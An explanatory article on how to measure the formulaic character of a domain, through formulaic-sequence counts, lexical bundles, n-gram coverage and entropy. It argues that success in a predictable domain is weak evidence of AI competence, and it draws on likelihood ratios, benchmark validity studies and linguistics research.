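# Measuring how formulaic a domain is before crediting AI with competence in it

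## Why a predictable domain weakens the evidence for competence

A domain is a bounded kind of task or conversation, such as chest X-ray reports, airline customer service or small talk. A domain is formulaic if the people working in it reuse the same phrases, usually give the same answers, or keep meeting the same questions. When an AI system does well in a domain, people often infer that it has the skill the domain requires. That inference is weaker when the domain is more formulaic. For example, a radiology report that reads like a radiologist's is evidence of diagnostic skill only to the extent that a system without that skill would have had trouble writing it.

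Methods for measuring how formulaic a domain is come from separate fields. Linguists count formulaic sequences, which are strings of words that speakers appear to store and use whole. Information theorists estimate entropy, the average uncertainty about what comes next in a text. People who test AI systems compare them with blind baselines, which are deliberately incapable systems such as a fixed template. Each method has an established literature, but no accepted index combines them, and using them together to correct claims about AI has only been proposed.

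### The inference as a likelihood ratio

Suppose a system passes a test. How far the pass supports the claim of skill depends on two probabilities:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{skill})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{no skill})}$$

By Bayes' theorem, one multiplies the odds of skill before the test by this ratio to get the odds after it. (Odds are the probability that something is so, divided by the probability that it is not.)

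In a hypothetical predictable domain, a skilled system passes a test 90% of the time and an unskilled one 80%. The skilled system is only about 1.1 times as likely to pass, so an observer who initially saw a 50% chance that a system was skilled would raise that to about 53% after it passed. If the unskilled system passed only 5% of the time in a less predictable domain, and the skilled one still passed 90%, the ratio would be 18 and the same observer would end at about 95%. The difference comes entirely from the unskilled system's pass rate, which reports of AI performance often leave out.

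The absolute size of the probabilities does not affect the result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains. A very hard test that skilled systems pass 9% of the time and unskilled ones 0.5% also has a ratio of 18. The classical school of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson rejects this account of evidence, but a rival approach leads to the same conclusion about the predictable domain. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) describes the philosopher Deborah Mayo's "severity" requirement, under which a test does not warrant a claim if the claim would probably have passed even if it were false. A test that unskilled systems pass 80% of the time therefore does not warrant a claim of competence.

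A longer test helps only if the evaluator knows fairly well how often unskilled systems pass. Suppose a system passes 90 of 100 independent items. If unskilled systems pass 80% of such items, the combined likelihood ratio is about 39, which is strong evidence of competence. If they pass 88%, the ratio is only about 1.2, so the evaluator cannot rely on a guess. The items may also not be independent, because one shortcut in a conventional domain can work on many of them at once.

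Clever Hans, a horse famous in the 1900s for seeming to do arithmetic, is the standard case of misjudging how likely success is without competence. According to *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025), the horse's owner was unconsciously giving him cues to the right answer. With those cues, a horse that knew no arithmetic could regularly get the sums right, though onlookers had assumed it would almost never do so.

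### Three things "formulaic" can mean

At least three properties of a task can raise the unskilled pass rate, and the word "formulaic" covers all of them loosely.

Wording predictability is how well one can guess a domain's wording from its conventions. For example, most sentences in a bank's letters about loan applications are the same for every customer, so someone who knew nothing about banking could write a passable letter after reading three or four. But knowing these conventions wouldn't help them predict whether the bank will grant a loan, because that depends on the applicant's income and debts.

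Answer predictability is how well one can guess the correct answer or action without the information or skill that the task is meant to test. Someone in a desert town who answers "no" every day when asked whether it will rain tomorrow will have an excellent record without knowing any meteorology, even if they word the answer differently each time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts a case from 1884, when Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of experimental tornado forecasts. Because tornadoes are rare, correct forecasts of "no tornado" make up most of his record. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, rescores the forecasts and finds a 36% improvement over random chance. The forecasts therefore showed some skill, but a raw count of correct forecasts is a poor measure of how much.

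Familiarity is how close a task is to material the system trained on. A student who has already practised on the exact exam paper may score full marks even if the questions are unusually worded and impossible to guess. Unlike the other two properties, familiarity depends on the test-taker as well as the task, so the same paper is unfamiliar to a student who hasn't practised on it.

Any of these three problems can occur without the others, so fixing one may not fix the rest. Writing new exam questions removes familiarity, but new days in the desert town are as easy to guess as old ones. If the examiner grades the loan letter for style, predictable wording inflates the result. If the examiner grades only the decision, the standard phrases don't raise the score, but "approve" is still a safe guess at a bank that approves nearly everybody.

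### What a language model does

Most of the AI systems at issue are language models or contain one. A language model calculates how probable each possible next piece of a text is, given the pieces before it. To write, it selects a probable piece, appends it and repeats the calculation. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Common strings tend to be single tokens. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of "100" and "99", which a model may handle as single units, whereas a long number is split into several.

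Developers first train the model on an enormous corpus, or collection of texts, gathered mainly from the web. The model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that came next in the text. The program then uses the error to make small changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Developers usually train the model further on particular tasks or on people's judgements of which answers are better.

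An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. "Keys are" is a two-word n-gram, or bigram. Many measures of formulaic text count n-grams, and a table of these counts is a crude language model. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) shows what such a model can and cannot do. A bigram table can favour "the keys are on the table" over "the keys is on the table" because "keys are" is more common than "keys is". It has no way to match the verb to its subject in "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", where six words separate them. The paper's sample from a three-word model trained on *Moby Dick* begins "The meaning of life is gulped and gone", and the rest is just as nonsensical.

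Modern models do handle the kitchen cabinet example. Language models also do more than paste stored phrases together. Mahowald and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in which strings of up to four words in the output had often appeared in the training corpus, while strings of five or more were mostly new. But training on word prediction gives a model excellent command of a domain's conventions, and if those conventions are enough to pass a test, passing is weak evidence of any further competence.

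### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence, which people tend to confuse. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, such as knowing that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, or that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are". Functional competence is using language to accomplish things in the world. It draws on abilities that are not specific to language, including reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and working out what other people think and want.

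Mahowald and colleagues use evidence from the human brain to argue for separating language from thought. People with severe aphasia, a loss of language that typically follows a stroke, may still play chess, do arithmetic and find their way through complicated social situations. Conversely, people with semantic dementia go on speaking but have trouble with tasks that require knowledge of the world, such as the fact that pumpkins are typically orange. In everyday life, language and thought occur together so reliably that listeners treat good language as a sign of good thinking. Mahowald and colleagues regard this as a fallacy that led people to attribute intelligence even to Eliza, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s.

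A language model can write acceptable English for a good part of its training without the abilities a reader might assume lie behind it. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, examined ten saved versions of an open model, OLMo-2 7B, from early in its training (1 billion tokens) to the end of the main phase (about 4 trillion). They gave each version short openings to continue, such as "Once upon", and used a second model to grade the grammar. Well-formed prose appeared between 5 and 13 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the way through. Scores on school mathematics, science questions and commonsense reasoning kept improving after that. Fluent wording is therefore nearly as probable without these abilities as with them, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is mainly evidence of formal competence.

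Not every non-linguistic task came late. The easiest in the study was telling properly nested brackets from improperly nested ones. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier offer two possible explanations, one of which is a small example of answer predictability. Some of the wrong strings contain a pair of neighbours that no correct string can contain, such as an opening curly bracket followed directly by a closing round one. A bigram table could detect those strings without tracking the nesting.

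It is less clear whether formal and functional competence also rely on separate mechanisms inside a model. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for the "circuits", or minimal sets of internal connections, that carry out ten tasks in five models. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks, but they also overlapped little with each other. A divide between formal and functional tasks did emerge when the researchers tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. The argument about evidence doesn't depend on whether the mechanisms are separate, because it requires only that a system can have good form without the corresponding function.

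Mahowald and colleagues also judged that the functional competence of language models was patchy. That judgement was based on systems such as GPT-3 and GPT-4 and is now out of date. By 2025, Hanna and colleagues had noted that intensive further training had markedly improved reasoning. The distinction between formal and functional competence still matters, because a capable model and an incapable one may both write a flawless paragraph, so the paragraph alone is not enough to tell them apart.

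### What a correction can and cannot deliver

Estimating the unskilled pass rate lets an evaluator replace a broad claim with a narrower, better-supported one. For example, "the system can assess credit" might become "the system decides these applications correctly more often than a rule that approves everyone". *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes the general procedure for benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a scoring rule. A score measures performance on one dataset. Any larger conclusion needs further assumptions, and researchers should narrow the conclusion when the evidence for an assumption is poor. The paper uses the example of ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. When researchers rebuilt it using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. This result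 supports claims about which models are better at classifying images much more than claims about how often they err.

This kind of overreach is common enough that researchers study it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. They consider GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but ask for more care when people extend the result to "logical reasoning". Some benchmark designers already limit their claims to performance. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) argues that its scores reflect observed performance and not underlying competence, despite the word "understanding"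 in its title.

This method cannot determine whether a system understands. The likelihood ratio requires a pass rate under each hypothesis, and nobody can say how often a system without understanding would pass until understanding, and the behaviour that follows from it, have been defined. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that a capability is a theoretical quantity that has to be inferred, because it cannot be measured directly as height can. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) concludes that attributing reasoning or similar capabilities to a model requires a theory relating each capability to others and to test results. Neither side of the debate over whether these systems understand has been settled, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that cognitive capacities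 come in degrees and that it is premature to dismiss the possibility.

A weak result also doesn't show that the skill is missing. A ratio near 1 means that the test could not distinguish skilled systems from unskilled ones, so the result barely changes the odds that a system has the skill. Even outright failure can have other explanations. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses the difficulty language models had counting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, with no direct access to the letters, so the failure looks more like a limit of perception than of thought. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that cannot answer in the format a test requires but still assigns the higher probability to the right completion. Subtracting a baseline from that model's score would not reveal the skill that the answer format had hidden.

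## Counting formulaic sequences in a genre

A genre is a kind of text or speech with its own usual wording and structure, such as the medicine leaflet or the sports commentary. To measure how predictable a genre's wording is, linguists often count its formulaic sequences. Their criteria for what qualifies as one differ so much that estimates of how much English text is formulaic range from 15% to well over half.

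### Ready-made phrases and free choices

The usual definition comes from Alison Wray's 2002 book *Formulaic Language and the Lexicon*. A formulaic sequence is a string of words or other elements, possibly with gaps, that "is, or appears to be, prefabricated", meaning that speakers retrieve it whole from memory instead of building it from words and grammar. The examples in Wray's *What Do We (Think We) Know About Formulaic Language?* (2012) range from "by and large", whose words give no clue to its meaning, to "have a nice day", which is literal.

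In 1987 the linguist John Sinclair contrasted two ways of producing and understanding sentences. Under the open-choice principle, a speaker can fill each position in a sentence with any word that grammar and sense allow. Under the idiom principle, the speaker picks a ready-made phrase as a single choice. According to Wray's summary, Sinclair proposed that people try the idiom principle first and break a phrase into words only if they have to. For example, someone who hears "of course" understands the phrase as a whole, without working out what "course" contributes.

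Wray's definition includes "or appears to be" because storage in memory is hard to observe. The best evidence comes from experiments on speed, many of which Conklin and Schmitt (2012) review in *The Processing of Formulaic Language*. In one, Underwood, Schmitt and Galpin tracked readers' eyes and found that native speakers looked at "teeth" less often, and for less time, at the end of "by the skin of his teeth" than in "the dentist looked at his teeth". This doesn't prove that readers store the idiom whole. Schmitt, Sonbul and colleagues point out in *Formulaic Language and Collocation* that people may assemble a familiar phrase faster because its words are predictable, and that whole-phrase storage may be only a metaphor.

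A phrase can also be formulaic for only one person, such as a private catchphrase. In *Formulaic sequence (FS) cannot be an umbrella term in SLA* (second language acquisition), Myles and Cordier (2017) want separate names for what is formulaic in a language and what is formulaic for an individual. Measuring a genre requires only the phrases that its users share. Researchers can therefore count repeated strings in texts without settling whether people store them whole in memory.

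### How much of English is formulaic

Conklin and Schmitt bring together estimates by Erman and Warren, Foster, Biber and colleagues, Howarth, Rayson, Oppenheim and Sorhus. They conclude that formulaic language makes up between a third and a half of discourse, but the individual estimates vary much more widely than that range.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Erman and Warren (2000) | Word combinations that native speakers prefer to an equally possible alternative | 52–58% of the language analysed |
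| Foster (2001) | Phrases that native-speaking judges marked as formulaic in transcripts of unplanned speech | 32% |
| Biber and colleagues (1999) | Words inside strings that recur above a set frequency | About 30% of conversation, 21% of academic prose |
| Howarth (1998) | Uses of frequent verbs, in academic writing, that belonged to an idiom or a restricted pairing | 31–40% of uses |
| Rayson (2008) | Text that an analysis with the program Wmatrix classed as formulaic | 15% |
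| Oppenheim (2000) | Strings that speakers repeated exactly between practising a short speech and giving it | 48–80%, average 66% |
| Sorhus (1977) | Formulaic items in spontaneous Canadian English speech | One item every five words |

Much of the variation in these estimates comes from the criterion each study used. Erman and Warren's is generous because nearly any habitual pairing of words has an alternative that speakers could have used and didn't. Foster's judges had to notice a phrase before they could mark it, and people easily overlook dull strings like "at the end of the". The frequency count by Biber and colleagues includes those strings but misses idioms that everyone knows and few people use.

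The percentages are also shares of different things. Howarth's is a share of verb uses, and Sorhus's figure is a rate, which doesn't show how many words the items contained. Oppenheim measured how much speakers repeated themselves, so a phrase that a speaker invented while practising would count if the speaker used it again in the final speech. None of these numbers can serve as the normal level of formula in English for judging a genre measured with a different count. The two figures from Biber and colleagues can be compared with each other because the same procedure produced both.

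### Lexical bundles

Biber and colleagues called the strings they counted lexical bundles, a term they introduced in the *Longman Grammar of Spoken and Written English*. A lexical bundle is a run of words that recurs often in a genre, whatever its grammar or meaning. "I don't know if" is one, although it isn't a complete phrase. According to Biber (2009), in *A corpus-driven approach to formulaic language in English*, a string must occur at least 10 times per million words (40 in some of the more detailed analyses) and in at least five different texts, so that one writer's favorite phrase doesn't qualify.

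The 1999 study applied these conditions to about five million words each of conversation and academic prose. Conversation had many more distinct bundles, and the difference was greater for four-word bundles than for three-word ones. Biber finds this somewhat surprising because people tend to think of conversation as spontaneous and of academic prose as stiff.

Besides counting raw frequency, some linguists find such strings with the mutual information score, which compares how often words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Biber shows that mutual information favours technical terms made up of content words, whereas frequency favours strings that mix content words with function words such as "of" and "the". A genre full of technical terms might therefore rank high on mutual information and low on frequency.

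The frequency threshold makes it hard to compare collections of different sizes. Researchers convert a rate such as 20 per million words into a number of occurrences, which is five in a collection of 250,000 words and two in a collection of 100,000. In *Comparing lexical bundles across corpora of different sizes*, Bestgen (2019) tested whether this conversion is fair by drawing 100,000 random samples for each combination of collection, sample size and string length, and counting the bundles in each sample. At the same rate, the smaller samples produced more bundles than the full collection, in some conditions more than twice as many, even though both contained the same kind of text.

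Bestgen's explanation is that rare strings vastly outnumber common ones, so when the threshold falls to a handful of occurrences, many rare strings pass it by chance. Researchers have compared collections as unequal as 39,000 and 5.3 million words, and a difference in bundles between two such collections may reflect only their difference in size. The simplest remedy is to compare collections of about the same size, as the original comparison of conversation with academic prose nearly did.

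### Frames with an open slot

Counting only fixed strings understates how formulaic academic prose is. Biber found that the common patterns in conversation tend to be fixed, while those in academic writing are mostly frames, in which function words stay the same around a slot that takes different content words. "The size of the", "the shape of the" and "the position of the" all use one frame, but a count of four-word strings treats them as unrelated. Gray and Biber, in *Lexical frames in academic prose and conversation*, give the examples "I don't * to" and "it is * to", where the asterisk marks the slot.

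Other linguists call the same thing a phrase frame. Once a researcher has found the frames, the question is how freely people fill their slots, since a slot that nearly always takes the same word is close to being fixed. Forsyth and Grabowski (2015), in *Is there a formula for formulaic language?*, tested ten indices of this freedom on collections of routine and creative writing. Four were existing measures:

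- Roemer's VPR, or variant-to-frame ratio, divides the number of different fillers by the number of times the frame occurs.
- The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, adds up the squares of the fillers' shares.
- Simpson's diversity index comes from ecology. In its common form it is one minus that sum.
- Relative Shannon entropy measures uncertainty about the filler as a fraction of the greatest uncertainty possible with that many fillers.

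A made-up example shows how they work. Suppose "I don't * to" occurs ten times, with "want" in the slot seven times, "have" twice and "need" once. The variant-to-frame ratio is 3/10, or 0.3. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, and Simpson's index is 0.46. With $p_i$ for the share of each filler and $k$ for the number of different fillers, relative entropy in its usual form is

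$$H_{rel} = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 k} = \frac{1.16}{1.58} \approx 0.73$$

(The entropy rate applies the same notion of uncertainty to every next word in a text, not to one slot.)

The indices can give conflicting results. If "want" and "have" each filled the slot five times, relative entropy would reach its maximum of 1, because the two fillers are equally likely. The variant-to-frame ratio would drop to 0.2, because there are only two different fillers in ten occurrences. An index that measures only how evenly the fillers occur can therefore rate a frame as highly variable even when very few different words fill its slot.

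Forsyth and Grabowski report that their new measure, Hapaxity, best met their criteria. It is named after hapaxes, items that occur only once, like "need" in the example. Forsyth and Grabowski then used scores for individual frames to estimate how much a genre relies on formulas. No index has become standard since. Six years later, Forsyth wrote that linguists still had no widely accepted way to place a text on the scale from creative to formulaic.

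### Coverage, step by step

Forsyth's later method gives a single percentage for a text or a genre. It addresses a problem with lists of frequent n-grams, where a long formula appears as several fragments. In *Cascading collocations*, Forsyth (2021) found two six-word strings that each occurred 175 times in a sample of UN Security Council resolutions: "adopted by the security council at" and "by the security council at its". Both evidently come from one seven-word formula, so adding up the entries would count most of its words twice. Forsyth instead checks each word in the texts to see whether any frequent n-gram covers it.

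1. Sort the texts by genre and list the most frequent n-grams in each genre. Forsyth's trial used n-grams of three to six words, with a cut-off at the top 80.
2. Go through a text and mark every word that lies inside any n-gram on the list for its genre. A word that lies inside several overlapping n-grams still counts only once.
3. Divide the marked part of the text by the whole. The result is the text's coverage.

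One can do the division in words or characters. Forsyth expects characters to be slightly more sensitive, but the two results usually agree closely.

Forsyth illustrates the method with an imaginary collection of political propaganda that keeps repeating "securing a better future for hardworking families". If the list contains only five-word n-grams, the slogan supplies three of them: "securing a better future for", "a better future for hardworking" and "better future for hardworking families". In the sentence "We are committed to securing a better future for hardworking families throughout Britain", the word "better" lies inside all three n-grams and "securing" inside only one, but each counts once. The n-grams cover seven of the 13 words, or 54%, and a little over 55% of the characters. Because they overlap, they also recover the whole seven-word slogan, though each is only five words long.

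Forsyth applied the method to seven genres. The coverage figures below come from a random sample of 1,117 of the 1,807 texts, and the other columns describe the full collections.

| Genre | Character coverage | Median text length (words) | Size of collection (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer labels | 23.6% | 129 | 15,781 |
| Wine labels | 20.0% | 125 | 11,474 |
| UN Security Council resolutions | 17.6% | 635 | 248,676 |
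| Medicine leaflets | 13.3% | 946 | 482,373 |
| Travel forum posts with few replies | 9.2% | 56 | 14,898 |
| Travel forum posts with many replies | 8.3% | 80 | 65,494 |
| Edith Wharton's stories | 3.2% | 8,228 | 365,158 |

The most formulaic text was the back label of a low-alcohol Czech lager, at 57.5%. The most formulaic story by Wharton, an American novelist of the late 19th and early 20th centuries, reached 4.65%. The most common string in the medicine leaflets, "tell your doctor", makes up 0.29% of their text, about four times the share of Wharton's most common string, "one of the", in her stories.

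Forsyth also tested the lists on the remaining 690 texts, which weren't used to compile them. The beer-label list covered nothing in 573 of these, so its n-grams aren't just common English. A program that assigned each text to the genre whose list covered most of it was right 82% of the time. Of its 125 errors, 107 were confusions between the two sets of forum posts, which come from the same forum. The lists evidently capture wording that belongs to a genre.

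### How far to trust a coverage figure

The percentages are less reliable. The genre figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the same texts that supplied the n-grams, so a string that recurs there only by accident still adds to coverage. The cut-off at the top 80 n-grams is also arbitrary, and the top 200 would have given higher figures, since adding n-grams usually raises coverage and never lowers it.

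The size of the collection also affects coverage. If 80 three-word strings each occur twice and never overlap, they cover 480 words. That is 4.2% of a collection as large as the wine labels, more than the whole figure for Wharton, but only 0.1% of a collection as large as the medicine leaflets. Small collections can therefore get substantial coverage from very little repetition, and the two genres at the top of the table have two of the three smallest collections.

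Comparisons between genres are safer when the collections are similar in size. The beer labels and the forum posts with few replies each contain about 15,000 words, and the labels have two and a half times the coverage of the posts. Among the large collections, the leaflets have four times the coverage of Wharton's stories, despite being the larger collection. These differences are too big for collection size to explain. But the table doesn't establish that beer labels are more formulaic than Security Council resolutions, because the resolutions' collection is nearly 16 times as large.

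Text length has a similar effect on individual scores, so a ranking of single texts partly reflects how short they are. The 20 texts with the highest coverage are all under 300 words. Many Security Council resolutions end with the statement that the Council "decides to remain actively seized of the matter". Those eight words would make up 8% of the shortest resolution in the collection (102 words) and 0.15% of the longest (5,452 words). A 39-word forum post ranked sixth overall with 17 covered words.

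People also repeat words for reasons other than habit. "The democratic republic of the congo" is among the most frequent six-word strings in the resolutions because the Council repeatedly dealt with that country and had to name it. The count includes the name along with the Council's stock phrases. A researcher trying to separate repeated subject matter from repeated phrasing would have to remove such names first.

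Coverage also misses repetition that isn't word for word. Forsyth mentions two versions of a sentence from medicine leaflets, one asking patients to read the leaflet "before taking your tablets" and the other "before you take your medicine". They mean the same thing, but the n-grams at their ends don't match. A genre whose writers always send the same message but take care to reword it would get a low score.

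Some linguists question the term "formulaic" itself. Wray observes that people process both rare idioms such as "quid pro quo" and frequent, literal strings such as "at the end of" with unusual ease. Wray doubts that formulaic language is a single phenomenon, because frequency can't explain the ease with rare idioms and opaque meaning can't explain the ease with literal strings. Some theories of grammar treat every sentence as an instance of a stored pattern, which would make everything people say formulaic at some level. Trklja and Grabowski (2021), introducing the collection *Formulaic language*, find that all research on the subject shares only the assumption that people have used formulaic expressions repeatedly.

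Forsyth accepts that "formulaic sequence" has no agreed definition but measures it anyway, noting that ecologists have learned a good deal about biodiversity without a single way to measure it. This is reasonable if the aim is only to find out how much of a text stock wording could supply. Missing rare idioms does little harm, since they take up little space in most texts. Missed rewordings are a more serious problem because they can make a thoroughly routine genre look original.

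### Sublanguages and METEO

Forsyth suggests that a pattern such as "before [taking | you take] your [medicine | tablets]" could cover both versions of the leaflet sentence, but expects that finding such patterns automatically would be difficult. Linguists have written them by hand for some narrow genres. They call the language of such a genre a sublanguage, a term associated with the American linguist Zellig Harris. It is the restricted form of a language that people use for one specialised subject. It has a small vocabulary and its own grammar, which allows some sentences that would be wrong elsewhere.

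The best-known case in machine translation is METEO, which researchers at the Université de Montréal developed in the 1970s. The Canadian government used it for more than two decades to translate weather bulletins from English into French. METEO's grammar treated verbless phrases such as "Cloudy with a few showers" as normal, and its dictionary needed little beyond weather terms and place names. A simple program could translate most bulletins acceptably because their words had so few possible meanings and arrangements.

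METEO's claimed success covered only weather bulletins. The same group then worked on aircraft maintenance manuals, which have a far larger vocabulary and much longer, more complicated sentences. That system was too expensive, and the project ended in 1981. Success with the bulletins was poor evidence that METEO could translate English in general, including the manuals. It still deserved full credit for the bulletins, which were real translations that people relied on.

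### Choosing the right formula

Using formulas can still take skill. In 1983 Andrew Pawley and Frances Syder described what they called nativelike selection, the ability of native speakers to reliably choose the few sentences that sound normal from the vast number that grammar allows. For example, "your becoming my spouse is what I want" is grammatical, but no native speaker would propose marriage that way. Pawley and Syder argued that native speakers can make these choices because they know a huge stock of ready-made sentences and part-sentences.

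The same stock of formulas would explain fluency. According to Conklin and Schmitt, Pawley and Syder presented evidence that speakers can put together only one new clause of about eight to ten words at a time. Yet people say "You can lead a horse to water, but you can't make him drink" without hesitating. Professionals who must talk fast rely on formulas even more heavily. The linguist Koenraad Kuiper studied auctioneers and sports commentators and found that much of what they said was formulaic, though few people would call a good auctioneer unskilled for that.

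Studies of language learners show that a writer can use many formulaic sequences and still use them badly. Schmitt and colleagues describe a study in which Nadja Nesselhauf examined 1,072 verb-noun combinations in 32 English essays by German university students. Almost a quarter were wrong, often because the students had used a conventional pair in the wrong context. In a study of Hebrew-speaking learners by Laufer and Waldman, about a third of the collocations were odd, and the advanced learners produced more odd ones than the less advanced. Learners also rely on a few safe phrases. Chinese students, for example, overused "all over the world".

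Sometimes a speaker should avoid the formula. Wray cites research on defendants in court, who can seem insincere when they express regret in stock phrases. Knowing when a phrase will seem insincere requires some understanding of how other people will take it, which is part of functional competence and not just good form.

A system that regularly picks the right formula has shown competence, though of a narrower kind than the formula's content may suggest. The harder the choice, the more competence it has shown, but coverage doesn't measure that difficulty. For example, a bank's standard letters are equally repetitive whether it refuses half its applicants or almost none.

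Skill with formulas can also improve without other skills improving. Schmitt and colleagues report an experiment by Peters and Pauwels in which Dutch-speaking students learned academic phrases through direct instruction. Afterwards they used an average of ten in their writing, compared with 1.5 for students without the instruction. Their essays would have sounded more academic, but the count doesn't measure whether their arguments were any better.

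In aviation, "cleared for takeoff" gives a pilot permission to enter the runway and take off, and the wording is fixed to prevent misunderstanding. A trainee controller who always words the clearance correctly has learned something that matters for safety. But an examiner would have to look at the runway as well as the transcript to find out whether the trainee gives the clearance only when the runway is free.

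## Measuring the entropy of a genre

Entropy captures some of the reworded conventions that coverage misses, because it depends on how well a reader can predict each word, even if the exact string has not occurred before. Someone who has read a few medicine leaflets expects either "tablets" or "medicine" after "before taking your". Entropy also gives a rough estimate of how many different replies a domain allows, which helps show whether a system could succeed using stored answers.

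### Surprise, entropy and perplexity

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that a reader gave it before seeing it:

$$s(t_i) = -\log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The bar means "given", so the probability depends on all the earlier tokens. Surprise is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A token the reader was certain of has zero surprise, a token with a probability of 1/2 has 1 bit, and a token with a probability of 1/4 has 2 bits.

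Entropy is the average surprise for a reader who knows the true probabilities. Suppose a bank's letters continue after "Dear" with "customer" half the time, "Sir" a quarter of the time and "Madam" a quarter of the time. The surprises are 1, 2 and 2 bits, so the entropy at this point is

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{4}(2) + \tfrac{1}{4}(2) = 1.5 \text{ bits}$$

The entropy rate extends this to whole texts. It is the entropy per token of a very long text:

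$$h = \lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N} H(t_1, \dots, t_N)$$

Nobody knows the true probabilities of real language, so researchers use a model's probabilities instead. Cross-entropy is the model's average surprise. If a model gives "customer" 1/4, "Sir" 1/4 and "Madam" 1/2, its surprises are 2, 2 and 1 bits, and its cross-entropy on the bank's letters is 1.75 bits. The extra quarter of a bit is the price of having the wrong probabilities. No model can beat the true probabilities on average, so a cross-entropy is an upper limit on the entropy rate. For a text of $N$ tokens, researchers calculate

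$$\hat{h} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Perplexity is the same quantity without the logarithm, $e^{\hat{h}}$ if $\hat{h}$ is in nats or $2^{\hat{h}}$ if it is in bits. In the example, perplexity is 2.8 for the true probabilities and 3.4 for the model's. Samuelsson's *Grammar Specialization Through Entropy Thresholds* describes perplexity as a generalised branching factor. If every possible next word is equally likely, perplexity is the number of possible words. Otherwise, it is the number of equally likely words that would be just as hard to predict. Perplexity halves each time entropy falls by one bit.

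### From human guessers to language models

In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of printed English by having people read part of a passage and guess the next character until they got it right. The more attempts a character takes, the more information it carries, so the number of attempts shows roughly how much information is in the text. The result was about 1 bit per character. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry about 4.8 bits, so English text is about 80% redundant.

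Language models can now replace the human guessers. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran 925 Reddit stories through Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and recorded the probability it gave each actual next token. They fitted a line to the stories' total surprise against their length, and its slope was 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token, a perplexity of about 13. English tokens average three to four characters, so this is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, close to Shannon's estimate.

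Zhong and colleagues then measured samples of 50 texts from other genres. Children's stories had lower entropy rates than the Reddit fiction, and modern poetry had higher ones. Some of the difference may come from how the texts organise their content. The researchers had a language model divide each text into a few coherent parts, then keep dividing the parts until it reached single tokens. They compared the sizes of the parts with a theory in which every division falls at random and no part splits into more than $K$ smaller ones. The best-fitting $K$ was 2 for AI-written children's stories, 3 for children's stories by people, 4 for the Reddit fiction and 6 for poetry. With $K = 4$, the theory on its own gives an entropy rate of about 2.5 nats per token, very near the measured value.

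The agreement is striking, but the theory leaves out grammar, word choice and knowledge of the world, and language models produced both the divisions and the surprise figures. The researchers conclude only that the organisation of content is a major part of what makes text predictable. If so, counting repeated strings would miss that part.

### Novels, laws and recipes

In fiction, prestigious novels tend to have less predictable prose. In *Good Books are Complex Matters*, Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues (2024) used GPT-2 models to calculate the perplexity of 9,089 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. Novels by Nobel laureates and novels counted as canonical (for example, because they were in Penguin's classics series) had the highest perplexities. Bestsellers and books rated highly on Goodreads had below-average perplexity.

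Perplexity alone doesn't indicate quality. A page of scrambled words would score higher than a novel, and low perplexity suits a recipe, which readers usually want to be predictable.

Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, compared several practical genres with the Brown Corpus, a collection of general English on many topics. They trained two models, a table of three-word counts and a small neural network, on part of each collection and measured the surprise of every token in another part. The table below shows how far each genre's median surprise fell below that of the Brown Corpus.

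| Collection | Three-word counts (bits per token below Brown) | Neural network (bits per token below Brown) |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction novels | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Shakespeare | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| NASA directives | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| US federal law | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Recipes | 2.7 | 5.1 |

A collection on one subject is easier to predict than a varied one, which accounts for some of these differences. But the two literary collections are also narrow, since one is 20 classic novels in a single genre and the other is the work of a single author, and the laws, recipes and directives were still clearly more predictable. The NASA collection is much smaller than the others, so its models had less to learn from and its figures may understate how predictable the directives are.

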